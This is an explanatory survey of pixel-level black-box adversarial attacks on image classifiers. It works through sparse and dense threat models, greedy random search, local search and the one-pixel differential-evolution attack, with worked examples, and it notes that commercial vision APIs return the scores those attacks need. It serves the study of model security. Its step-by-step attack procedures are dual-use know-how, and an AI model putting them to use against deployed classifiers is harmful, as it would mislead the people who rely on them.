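# Pixel-level black-box attacks on image classifiers and the security of proprietary deployed models

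## What a pixel-level black-box attack is

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. In a pixel-level black-box attack, an attacker changes a picture's pixels until the classifier returns a wrong label, guided only by the classifier's answers. The attacker does not know the classifier's architecture (how its layers of computation fit together), its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) or its training data. Companies that sell image recognition usually keep all of these secret, so black-box attacks test how much protection the secrecy gives.

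### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, with one number for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers run many experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Pictures from ImageNet, the other common test set, usually enter a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

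The classifier turns these numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, use a toy picture of four grey pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. Their classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant:

```
cat  = 0.2·56 − 0.5·231  + 0.1·24 + 2.0·2 + 1.1 = −96.8
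dog  = 1.5·56 + 1.3·231  + 2.1·24 + 0.0·2 + 3.2 = 437.9
ship = 0.0·56 + 0.25·231 + 0.2·24 − 0.3·2 − 1.2 = 60.75
```

The label is "dog". (The lecture slide prints 61.95 for the ship, which omits the final −1.2.) Commercial deep neural networks stack many such layers with non-linear steps in between, and they also produce a list of scores. A final operation, the softmax, usually converts the scores into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It keeps their order, so the label stays the same.

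An attacker cares most about the margin: the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, writes it as

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), taken over all classes j other than y,

where x is the picture, y its true class and f_j(x) the score of class j. The attack succeeds exactly when m falls below zero. If the toy picture shows a dog, its margin is 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15.

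### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, though a person would still judge it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a photograph to a class of their choosing, and got AlexNet to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the field's standard taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, trace this weakness back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why adversarial examples exist and a much faster way to make them.

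### Sparse and dense attacks

The attacker must be limited in how much they can change the image, because replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat would change the classifier's label without causing it to make a mistake.

In a sparse attack the limit is a pixel budget, k. The attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any valid colour:

number of pixels i with x′_i ≠ x_i ≤ k.

Papers write this limit as ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k and call the attack an "l0" attack. A colour pixel counts once even if all three of its numbers change. On the toy picture with k = 1, the most damaging change is to raise the last pixel from 2 to 255. The cat's score rises by 2.0 × 253 = 506, to 409.2, the ship's drops to −15.15, and the dog's stays at 437.9. The margin shrinks from 377.15 to 28.7, but the label is still "dog". With k = 2, the attacker can also lower the pixel with value 231 to 0. The cat's score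 is then 524.7 and the dog's is 137.6, so the margin is −387.1 and the label changes to "cat".

That four-pixel picture is too small to show a recognizable dog, and changing two pixels alters half of it. Real attack budgets allow changes to a much smaller share of the image. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence, tests attacks that can change 10 or 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 (1% and 2.9% of the image) and 100 or 300 on ImageNet (0.2% and 0.6%). The best-known attack of this kind, the one-pixel attack, sets k to 1.

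In a dense attack every pixel may change, but each of its numbers may move by at most a small amount ε:

largest |x′_i − x_i| over all i ≤ ε, or ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

With ε = 8, the toy picture's pixel values of 56, 231, 24 and 2 can become 48, 223, 16 and 0. The last value drops by only 2 because pixels can't go below 0. (Papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1 write this ε as 8/255, or about 0.031.) The dog's score falls to 398.7 and the ship's to 57.75, which leaves a margin of 340.95. No other change within this ε reduces the margin further, and this one is far too small to change the classifier's answer.

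Dense attacks are powerful because images have many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that small changes that all push a score the same way can move it by ε × m × n, where n is how many numbers the picture has and m is the average size of their weights. For the dog, that is 8 × 1.225 × 4 = 39.2, exactly the drop above. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers instead of four, so with the same ε, changes too small to see can add up to a large one. Scores in a large model are also larger than in the toy example, so the exact figures do not carry over. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of .007 to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave an ImageNet photograph. On that network's scale, .007 is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

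Dense and sparse attacks produce images that look different to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes adversarial examples as images that the eye cannot tell from the originals, which fits dense attacks. A sparse attack can leave a few obvious specks, and the resulting image counts as an adversarial example only because a person would still name the object correctly.

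Both kinds of attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder. In the toy example, an attacker who wanted "ship" could not use the two-pixel change that produced "cat".

### Levels of attacker knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks as evasion, which means attacking a finished model while it is in use. In poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the model or its data during training. They also sort attackers by knowledge. White-box attackers know everything about the model, black-box attackers can use the system but know little or nothing else about it, and gray-box attackers fall in between, for example by knowing the architecture but not the weights. The answer to a query is what matters in a black-box attack, where a query is one picture sent to the target model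 and one reply received.

| Level | What the attacker has | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Architecture, weights, often training data | White-box |
| Scores | Confidence in one or more classes, for each query | Score-based |
| Label only | The winning class, for each query | Decision-based, hard-label |
| Transfer without queries | No replies from the target before the final picture | Transfer-based, non-interactive |

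With full access to the model, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which lists how fast and in which direction the model's error changes as each number in the picture changes. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues calculates the gradient once, then moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the error.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate its gradient. The attacker nudges one number in the image up a little, queries the model, nudges the number down, queries again, and divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two nudged values. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the starting point of ZOO, an attack that Chen and others published in 2017. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent it, but it takes two queries per number, so one full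 gradient requires 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 301,056 for an ImageNet one. ZOO therefore estimates the gradient only for randomly chosen numbers. Other score-based attacks do not estimate gradients. They try a change and keep it if the margin falls.

Labels alone give an attacker much less information. In the toy example, raising the last pixel to 255 removed more than nine tenths of the margin. An attacker who could see scores would know to keep that change, but one who could see only labels would get "dog" both before and after it, just as with a useless change. Label-only attacks therefore tend to start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and undo as much of the alteration as possible while the label stays wrong. *RLGPA* (2026) describes two such sparse attacks, Pointwise and SparseEvo, which both begin with a large set of changed pixels and reduce it.

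Attacks that use more information from the model have sometimes performed worse in practice than attacks that use less. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found only one designed for models that return confidences for just their top few classes, although many commercial services work that way. They adapted a leading score-based attack to that case, gave it the top class's confidence and 100,000 queries per picture, and compared it with a label-only attack called SignFlip. SignFlip did better over most of the range. This result reflects how little work had gone into top-few attacks, and does not prove that publishing confidences is harmless.

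Transfer attacks rely on another finding of Szegedy and colleagues, that an adversarial example made for one network often misleads a different one. Attackers prepare the picture on a surrogate model, which they own and can inspect, and then use it on the target. In the group's early tests on handwritten digits, pictures that one small network always misclassified caused error rates of 20.3% in a network of similar design and 2.7% in one of a different type. The transfer was far from reliable, but it was real, since stronger random noise caused no errors in the similar network.

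### What "no model knowledge" leaves out

An attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals still needs a way to query it, which means submitting images and seeing the replies. For sparse attacks, the submission method must also preserve individual pixels. PNG files store each pixel exactly, whereas JPEG compression blurs an isolated pixel into its surroundings. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to get malware past a victim's classifier but cannot query it, and so must rely on transfer.

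An attacker is also limited by the query budget, the largest number of queries they can make for one picture. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion keep it low. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically use fewer than 1,000 queries. A program can easily send that many, but a person standing in front of a camera would struggle to. A published result means little without the query budget, and readers also need to know which measure it uses. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly and an attack makes it err on 60 of those 90. The attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The robust accuracy, the share of all pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack, is 30%.

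The attacker usually also needs to guess which classes exist and what sort of pictures the model is meant to classify. For example, a label-only attack aimed at "cat" normally starts from a picture that the target model already classifies as a cat.

The guess matters most when an attack called black-box relies on a surrogate. Suya and colleagues call attacks hybrid when they combine queries to the target with a surrogate, for instance to find a good starting point. GreedyPixel, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lists among the black-box sparse attacks, changes pixels one at a time in an order that comes from gradients. An outsider can't get gradients from a secret model and would have to take them from a surrogate. Using a surrogate also assumes some knowledge about the target. Suya and colleagues found that in the most heavily studied transfer setting, the surrogate's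 training data come from the same source as the target's, and that attacks can be much less successful without that overlap. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of roughly similar data, which is probably what a real outsider could collect. A high success rate with a surrogate trained on the target's own data set is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a proprietary model.

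### Why a secret model still has an open side

A company can keep its model's weights secret while letting paying customers send images and receive predictions. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its image-recognition service Rekognition returns up to 1,000 label names with a confidence for each, omitting those below 55% unless the customer sets another threshold. For models that customers train on their own classes, AWS accepts a PNG or JPEG file and also returns names and confidences. Google Cloud returns ten labels by default, each with a score from 0 to 1. These services meet the conditions for a score-based attack, although the second-highest label may be missing from the reply. In that case, the attacker cannot compute the margin between the top two confidences but can still measure drops in the highest one.

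The company can make the replies less informative, cap the number of queries or charge more for them. But it cannot stop answering queries without withdrawing the product, and black-box attackers, as Vassilev and colleagues note, use interfaces "readily available for normal use". Hiding the weights better does not remove this access. Suya and colleagues consider a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The weights are then about as well hidden as they can be, but the attacker can still send as many queries as the hardware will process.

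## Theory: why trial and error can find the right pixels

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³, or about 17 million, colours, so trying every possible change to a single pixel would take about 17 billion queries. Attackers usually shorten the list by trying only extreme colours. If a score rises or falls steadily as one colour number grows, its lowest point is at 0 or 255. Setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 255 gives 2³ = 8 colours, including black, white and pure red. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) tests every pixel at these eight corners of the colour cube, which leaves 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 possible single-pixel changes, few enough to try them all.

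Exhaustive search is infeasible for larger sets of pixels. There are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, and 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) ways to colour each choice. At a billion queries per second, trying each choice of positions just once would take more than 10²⁵ years. Yet attacks that use only the model's scores regularly find a working set of 20 pixels within 10,000 queries. This is possible because any set that brings the margin below zero is enough, even if it is not the best one, and each query shows whether the margin has fallen.

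### Random search

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, build their sparse attack on random search, a general method that goes back to 1963. It runs as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random, give each a random extreme colour, query the model and note the margin.
2. Restore one or more of the changed pixels to their original colours, and give random extreme colours to the same number of untouched pixels.
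3. Query the model with the new picture.
4. If the margin fell, keep the new picture. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the margin drops below zero or the query budget runs out.

Step 4 is known as greedy acceptance. Here is a possible run with k = 2 on the four-pixel picture from the previous section (56, 231, 24, 2), which has the label "dog" and a margin of 377.15. The attacker starts by setting the first pixel to 0 and the third to 255, which raises the margin to 732.05. The first swap restores the first pixel and sets the second to 255. The margin rises again, to 841.25, so the attacker undoes the swap. The next swap restores the third pixel and sets the fourth to 255. Now "cat" scores 398.0 and "dog" 353.9, so the margin is −44.1 and the attack has worked after three queries. The best two-pixel change would have lowered the margin to −387.1, but the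 attack only needs a negative margin.

Every picture in such a run stays within the pixel budget by construction. The budget is awkward for gradient methods, which are designed to make small, smooth changes to many numbers at once. Croce and colleagues also swap many pixels per step at first and fewer later, so that early steps search widely and later ones make fine corrections. The method needs the classifier's scores because step 4 compares margins.

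### An additive model of the search

A simple model in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts numbers on the value of greedy acceptance. Of the N pixels in a picture, γ are helpful. Each helpful pixel among the k changed ones lowers the margin by the same amount a, and the other pixels do nothing:

m = m₀ − a × (number of helpful pixels in the changed set).

The attack succeeds once the changed set contains r helpful pixels. The paper's example has N = 1,024, k = 20, γ = 50 and r = 10.

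Suppose that j of the 20 changed pixels are already helpful. Swapping one pixel lowers the margin only if the swap removes an unhelpful pixel, which has probability (20 − j)/20, and brings in a helpful one, which has probability (50 − j)/1,004. At the start j is 0 and the product is about 1 in 20, so the first helpful pixel takes 20.1 steps on average. The tenth takes 44.5, because fewer helpful pixels remain outside the set and many swaps would throw out a good one. The expected total (Proposition 2 in the paper) is

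```
sum over j = 0 to 9 of  20 × 1,004 / ((20 − j)(50 − j))
≈ 20 + 22 + 23 + 25 + 27 + 30 + 33 + 36 + 40 + 45
≈ 300 steps
```

Proposition 1 covers an attack that accepts every proposal and has no useful gradient to guide it. Its changed set is never better than a random draw of 20 pixels. The chance that a random draw contains ten helpful ones is at most

C(20,10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ = 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

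where C(20,10) is the number of ways to pick 10 pixels out of 20. That means one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps at best. (The formula overstates the chance, and an exact count gives about one in 250 million.) The greedy attacker keeps each helpful pixel as it turns up, while the other has to find ten at once.

The number of steps greedy search needs depends more on the share of pixels that are helpful than on the size of the picture. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 picture. If the same share of them were helpful, about 4.9%, greedy search with k = 20 and r = 10 would still take only about 270 steps. If only 50 were helpful, it would take about 15,000.

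Much of the speed comes from allowing half of the changed pixels to be useless. Croce and colleagues had already derived nearly the same sum for a linear classifier, but they required all k changed pixels to be among the most harmful. With the numbers above, that would take about 2,070 steps, including about 650 for the last pixel alone. An attacker on a linear model could do better by testing each of the 1,024 pixels once and picking the most harmful ones. Random search takes even longer if it must find the very best set. Neumann (2020) proved in *Improved Runtime Results for Simple Randomised Search Heuristics on Linear Functions* that when items differ in value and only a limited number may be chosen, a simple random local search needs an expected time that grows with the square of the number of items.

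### How closely real classifiers fit the model

The model makes four simplifying assumptions: all helpful pixels help equally, the other pixels do no harm, effects add up regardless of which other pixels have changed, and every new pixel immediately gets its best colour. A black-box attacker can't rely on the last assumption. If only one of the eight extreme colours worked at each helpful pixel, the expected number of steps would rise from 300 to about 2,400.

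There is good evidence that effects add up, at least for pairs of changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran searches on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet classifiers and stopped them just before step 1,000. On 64 pictures per classifier that had resisted the attack until then, it measured how the margin moved after adding one changed pixel, after removing one, and after doing both. The correlation between the sum of the two separate effects and the joint effect was 0.95 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.98 to 1.00 for the other 16 classifiers. The test doesn't show whether ten changes add up as closely, and it has no bearing on the assumption of equal worth.

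The same experiments provide a rough check on the pace of the search in the worked example, where the share of random swaps that lower the margin falls from 5% to 2.2%. The researchers estimated that the share at the point where they stopped was 0.2% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 0.9% to 2.8% for the other CIFAR-10 classifiers and 5.2% to 15.6% for the ImageNet ones. The example's rates are therefore plausible for many classifiers but ten times too high for one of the most common kinds. The estimates are pessimistic because these images were hard to attack. However, a successful swap may lower the margin only slightly in a real classifier, whereas each one covers a tenth of the distance in the example.

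### Why a gradient can mislead

An attacker with full access to the model can calculate its gradient, but sparse attacks based on the gradient often fail. This is because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to a pixel, while a sparse attack makes large changes.

Lemma 1 of the paper makes this exact. Let the pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel, v the change to that pixel, and C the number of colour channels (three for a colour picture). The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v. If Δm is the true change, then

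|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2,

where λ measures how fast the gradient itself can turn as the pixel's colour moves. The proof follows the pixel from its old colour to the new one. Along the way the gradient can drift from its starting value by at most λ times the distance covered. Adding up this drift over the whole path gives λ|v|²/2, where |v| is the length of the change, and |v|² is at most C because no channel can move by more than 1.

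For example, suppose that moving one grey pixel by t changes the margin to 1 − 2t + 3t². The slope at t = 0 is −2, so the gradient predicts that a full change (t = 1) will reduce the margin from 1 to −1 and the attack will succeed. The true margin at t = 1 is 2, so the model is further from misclassifying the image than before. Here λ is 6 and the prediction error is 3, which equals the lemma's upper bound. In a dense attack with ε = 8/255, the pixel moves only about 1/32 as far. The predicted effect shrinks 32-fold and the possible prediction error about 1,000-fold, so the prediction for each pixel is much more reliable.

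Measurements on real classifiers fit this account. On five ImageNet classifiers, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing a pixel was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were at best nearly useless. For the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted gains on two of these classifiers, the gradient predicted that changing one pixel would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. This is consistent with the evidence that effects add up, because the effects of two pixels can add almost exactly even when the slope at either pixel is a poor guide to its full effect.

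A misleading gradient does the most damage to an attack that follows it without checking whether each step helps. Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) has full access to the model and accepts every step it computes. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained to resist sparse attacks, the better of sPGD's two versions left robust accuracy at 75.0% with k = 20 and 10,000 steps. Sparse-RS, which uses only the model's output scores, lowered it to 35.2%. Sparse-RS did better than sPGD on nine of the 17 classifiers and worse on the other eight (with k = 50 on ImageNet).

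Keeping a model secret still gives some protection, because an attacker who has its gradient can combine it with greedy acceptance. The paper's attack does this by using the gradient to propose changes and keeping them only if they work. When the researchers made the attack accept every proposal, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests. It rose by only 1.3 to 5.9 points when they removed the gradient from a nearly identical version but kept greedy acceptance. On ImageNet, the gap between the gradient-guided attack and Sparse-RS was 1.8 to 13.9 points.

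Those figures are from after 10,000 steps, and an attacker limited to few queries would suffer more from not having the gradient. In the first 100 steps, gradient-guided proposals lowered the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones on nine of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. For many models, then, the main effect of hiding the weights is that a sparse attack needs more queries. We cannot use the lemma to predict how many more for a given model, because nobody measured λ and the gradients of common networks jump at some points instead of changing smoothly.

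### Few-pixel attacks as slices

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes the same search geometrically. Treat an image of three grey pixels as a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per pixel. Changing one pixel moves the point along one of three perpendicular lines through it, and changing two moves it within one of three planes. A few-pixel attack therefore searches only such lines or planes, but can follow them to the edge of the space, while a dense attack searches a small box around the point in every direction.

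In a colour picture, each pixel adds three dimensions, one for each channel. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in 3,072 dimensions, and a one-pixel attack searches 1,024 three-dimensional cubes that all contain that point. The 8,192 candidates counted earlier are the corners of these cubes. A 20-pixel attack searches slices of 60 dimensions, and swapping one pixel for another moves the search to a slice that shares 57 of them.

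Changing one pixel a lot can move a picture about as far as changing every pixel a little. Turning one black pixel white moves the picture a straight-line distance of 255 × √3 ≈ 442 units, and changing all 3,072 of its numbers by 8 moves it 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443. This helps to explain why one pixel can matter so much. Su and colleagues use their results to question Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes add up. They argue that this accumulation may not be necessary, since one large change can be enough. The two accounts are compatible, because a linear classifier's score can shift when many numbers change a little or when one number with a large weight changes a lot, as happened with the last pixel of the toy picture.

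### Whether the helpful pixels exist

The additive model starts from the assumption that there are enough helpful pixels, and its results depend heavily on how many there are. With the other numbers unchanged, the same sum gives:

| Helpful pixels among 1,024 | Expected steps to find ten |
|---|---|
| 9 | Never succeeds |
| 10 | About 4,500 |
| 50 | About 300 |
| 200 | About 70 |

Some theorems show that adversarial examples must exist, but under conditions that real classifiers may not meet. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves one for sparse attacks, using the fact that most points in any large region of a high-dimensional space lie close to the region's boundary. According to *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019), this result guarantees an untargeted attack that changes on the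 order of √n pixels, where n is the size of the input. For n = 1,024, that is 32 pixels, up to a constant factor.

The matching theorem for dense attacks, as restated in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), requires the class to fill less than half of the space, a condition easily met with more than two classes. It also assumes a limit on how tightly the pictures of a class cluster. Shamir and colleagues object that real photographs may be a tiny fraction of everything a model would classify as "dog". If they sit deep inside that region, a theorem about typical points barely applies to them.

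Their own argument avoids this problem. Within a small enough region, a common type of network computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixels. If there are m classes, adjusting m pixels is generally enough to control all m scores at once. The attacker moves in many small steps and recalculates the weights whenever they change, but always adjusts the same pixels, so the number of changed pixels stays at m. One extra pixel helps the attacker get around dead ends. In a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with ten classes, 11 of the 784 pixels were enough to turn a 7 into any other digit, but 10 were not.

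This procedure needs full access to the network, and the theory allows pixel values outside the range that an image file can store. The theory also predicts about 1,000 pixels for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Sparse attacks on ImageNet often succeed with 50, although they usually accept any wrong label, which is an easier goal.

Only an exhaustive test can show for certain how vulnerable a particular model is to one-pixel attacks. *AESOP* (2023) reports such a test on three MNIST classifiers. Each greyscale picture has 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel can take 256 values, which gives 200,704 possibilities per picture. The researchers tried them all on 10,000 pictures. Only about 2% of the pictures had any pixel that could change the label on its own. No one-pixel attack could have worked on the rest, even with full access to the model. Vulnerable pixels usually had vulnerable neighbours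 and worked over a wide range of values, which supports the shortcut of trying only extreme colours.

Other classifiers are more exposed. When Su and colleagues changed single pixels at random in a noisy version of CIFAR-10, they fooled one network on 49.7% of the pictures, a second on 41.7% and a third on 15.6%. A complete search would have to test the 17 billion possibilities for each picture. *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an evolutionary search to look for many different pixels in the same picture that can each fool the model when changed alone. Every pixel it finds proves a weakness, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

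## The first experiments with single pixels, 2016 to 2019

Experiments on single pixels came before most of this theory. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) asked whether changing one pixel could make a network misclassify an image, and how strong the change would have to be. They called a pixel critical if changing it alone caused a misclassification, and they looked for critical pixels only in images the network already classified correctly.

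### Random pixels

Networks usually receive normalized pixel values, shifted and rescaled so that dark values are negative and bright ones positive. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan picked a pixel at random and replaced each of its colour values with p if it was positive and −p if it was negative. With p = 5, for example, a pixel of (0.4, −0.2, 1.1) becomes (5, −5, 5). They tested p values of 1, 5, 10 and 100 on four datasets of fairly small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL10 (photographs of objects, 96 by 96 pixels). They drew 1,000 test images from each dataset and made half as many random trials on each image as it had pixels, which is 512 trials for CIFAR-10. The attack was label-only, because the attacker only had to see whether the label changed.

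With p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels tried on CIFAR-10 were critical. Some pictures changed label even with p = 1, including one that went from automobile to truck and another from cat to dog. Critical pixels were rarer on MNIST, where most pixels belong to an empty background, and on STL10, where each pixel is a smaller part of the picture.

The 80% figure has a serious flaw, which the two researchers pointed out. Normalized values usually lie within a few units of zero, so a value of 100 represents a brightness that no image file can store. An attacker who has to upload a PNG could not send such a picture. The exhaustive MNIST test in the previous section used only valid values and found a critical pixel in only about 2% of pictures.

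For ImageNet they changed 50 random pixels at once and tried up to 5,000 random sets per picture, with larger values of p. Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 picture, the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture. Again, larger values of p made more of the random sets work.

### Greedy local search

To produce valid pictures, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had to choose pixels more carefully. Their second attack sees the network's confidence in the true class, which makes it score-based. It runs as follows:

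1. Pick 10% of the picture's pixels at random as candidates.
2. Set one candidate at a time to ±p, as in the random trials, query the network and note its confidence in the true class.
3. Choose the five candidates that lowered this confidence the most.
4. Multiply the colour values of these five pixels by 1.5. If a result falls outside the valid range, add or subtract the width of the range to bring it back in.
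5. Query the network with the new picture and stop if the label is wrong.
6. Otherwise, make a new list of candidates from all pixels within five rows and five columns of the five just altered. Leave out any pixel that the search has altered in the last 30 rounds, and return to step 2. Give up after 150 rounds.

(The printed pseudocode sorts the candidates in the opposite order, which would select the least useful ones, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

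Suppose the valid range runs from −2 to 2. Step 4 then turns the brightest values dark. A value of 0.8 becomes 1.2, but a value of 1.6 becomes 2.4, which is too high, so the attack subtracts 4 and gets −1.6.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every sparse attack as a local search over which pixels to change and which values to give them, and the attack described here was an early example. It tests pixels one at a time at one value, then changes five together to another value and keeps the change regardless of the result. Sparse-RS, by contrast, undoes a swap that fails to lower the margin. The earlier method can work only if the pixels' separate effects roughly add up and the effect of the trial value is similar enough to that of the final one.

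The table gives results for some of the networks. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported the total error under attack, which includes pictures that the network got wrong even without the attack. The success rates below correct for this, assuming those pictures stayed wrong. The networks for the four smaller collections used batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals between layers during training.

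| Pictures | Network | Error before attack | Error under attack | Attack success rate | Pixels changed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | Network-in-Network | 0.3% | 91.4% | 91% | 18 (2.2%) |
| MNIST | VGG | 0.4% | 93.5% | 93% | 17 (2.2%) |
| SVHN, 32 × 32 | Network-in-Network | 9.7% | 97.1% | 97% | 46 (4.5%) |
| SVHN | VGG | 4.8% | 81.1% | 80% | 56 (5.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Network-in-Network | 11.7% | 97.6% | 97% | 38 (3.8%) |
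| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 11.6% | 97.5% | 97% | 32 (3.2%) |
| STL10, 96 × 96 | Network-in-Network | 29.8% | 58.2% | 40% | 111 (1.2%) |
| STL10 | VGG | 26.5% | 65.8% | 53% | 102 (1.1%) |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | VGG CNN-S | 58.3% | 93.6% | 85% | 216 (0.4%) |
| ImageNet | VGG, 19 layers | 46.4% | 72.1% | 48% | 276 (0.6%) |

The attack succeeded on nearly every CIFAR-10 picture, and on ImageNet it changed only about 0.5% of the pixels. However, the ImageNet networks mislabelled roughly half of the pictures even without an attack, and the more accurate of the two networks in the table was much harder to fool.

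Local search often beat the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which needs full access to the network. On the CIFAR-10 Network-in-Network in the table, local search produced a total error of 97.6%, against 70.7% for the gradient method. The gradient method did better on the 19-layer ImageNet network, with 85.1% against 72.1%. Attackers with full access can use stronger methods than a single gradient step, so these comparisons do not show that attackers without access can generally match them.

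Two further results matter for services that return several labels. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without batch normalization, the attack raised the top-four error (the share of images whose true class is not among the top four labels) from 1.8% to 60% by changing about 7% of the pixels. In the 2017 version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. They turned 71% of the pictures from other classes into "airplane", but only 21% into "frog".

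The number of queries is harder to establish. The 2017 version gives the number of changed pixels as a limit on the average number of queries, but this does not fit the procedure, because step 2 uses one query for every candidate. The first round alone takes about 5,000 queries on an ImageNet picture. Each later round can have up to 5 × 11 × 11 = 605 candidates, so changing 216 pixels, five at a time, could take about 30,000 queries in total. Step 2 also places no limit on p, so some of the trial pictures may be invalid, even though the finished picture never is, and an ordinary upload form would not accept them.

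Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also tested a simple defence, adversarial training, in which the network's owner adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Resistance to new local-search attacks improved by only 1% to 2% on average. They attributed the small gain to the altered pictures looking unlike the original data, and suggested that examining the stream of queries might work better.

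### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai, of Kyushu University in Japan, released the first version of their one-pixel attack in October 2017. The attack changed exactly one pixel, unlike greedy local search, and used only colours that an image file can store, which the random trials of 2016 had not done. It attracted far more attention than the earlier work. The BBC's article *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* opened with a taxi that a computer had misclassified as a dog.

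Su and colleagues describe each possible change by five numbers (x, y, R, G, B), which give the pixel's column and row and its new amounts of red, green and blue. They use differential evolution, a general method that improves a population of candidates at once, to search for a good set of values. The attacker needs the network's confidences but not its gradients.

The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation, every candidate gets one child, and the attacker queries the network with the child's pixel in place. A child replaces its parent if it has a better score, or "fitness". On CIFAR-10, the score is the network's confidence in a chosen wrong class. The search tries to raise it and stops early if it passes 90%. On ImageNet, the score is the confidence in the true class, which the search tries to lower, stopping early if it drops below 5%. Otherwise, a run ends after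 100 generations.

To make a child, the method picks three other candidates at random, takes half the difference between two of them and adds it to the third. Here is one such step for an attacker who wants the label "cat":

```
A     = (12,  9, 200,  10,   90)
B     = (18, 15, 100, 200,   60)
C     = (14, 21,  40, 180,  160)
B − C = ( 4, −6,  60,  20, −100)

child = A + 0.5 × (B − C) = (14, 6, 230, 20, 40)
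```

The child turns the pixel in column 14, row 6 a strong red. If the network's confidence in "cat" is 4% with the parent's pixel and 9% with the child's, the child replaces the parent. The attack repeats this comparison for the other 399 candidates, so the generation takes 400 queries. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, confirms the factor of 0.5 and notes that the original attack used no crossover, so the child inherits none of its five numbers directly from its parent.

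Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign between B and C, where differential evolution normally has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus sign, the child above would be (28, 27, 270, 200, 200), with more red than a pixel can hold. Children's coordinates would average twice those of the existing candidates, so many would land outside the picture. The minus sign also narrows the search over time, because the differences shrink as the candidates become more alike.

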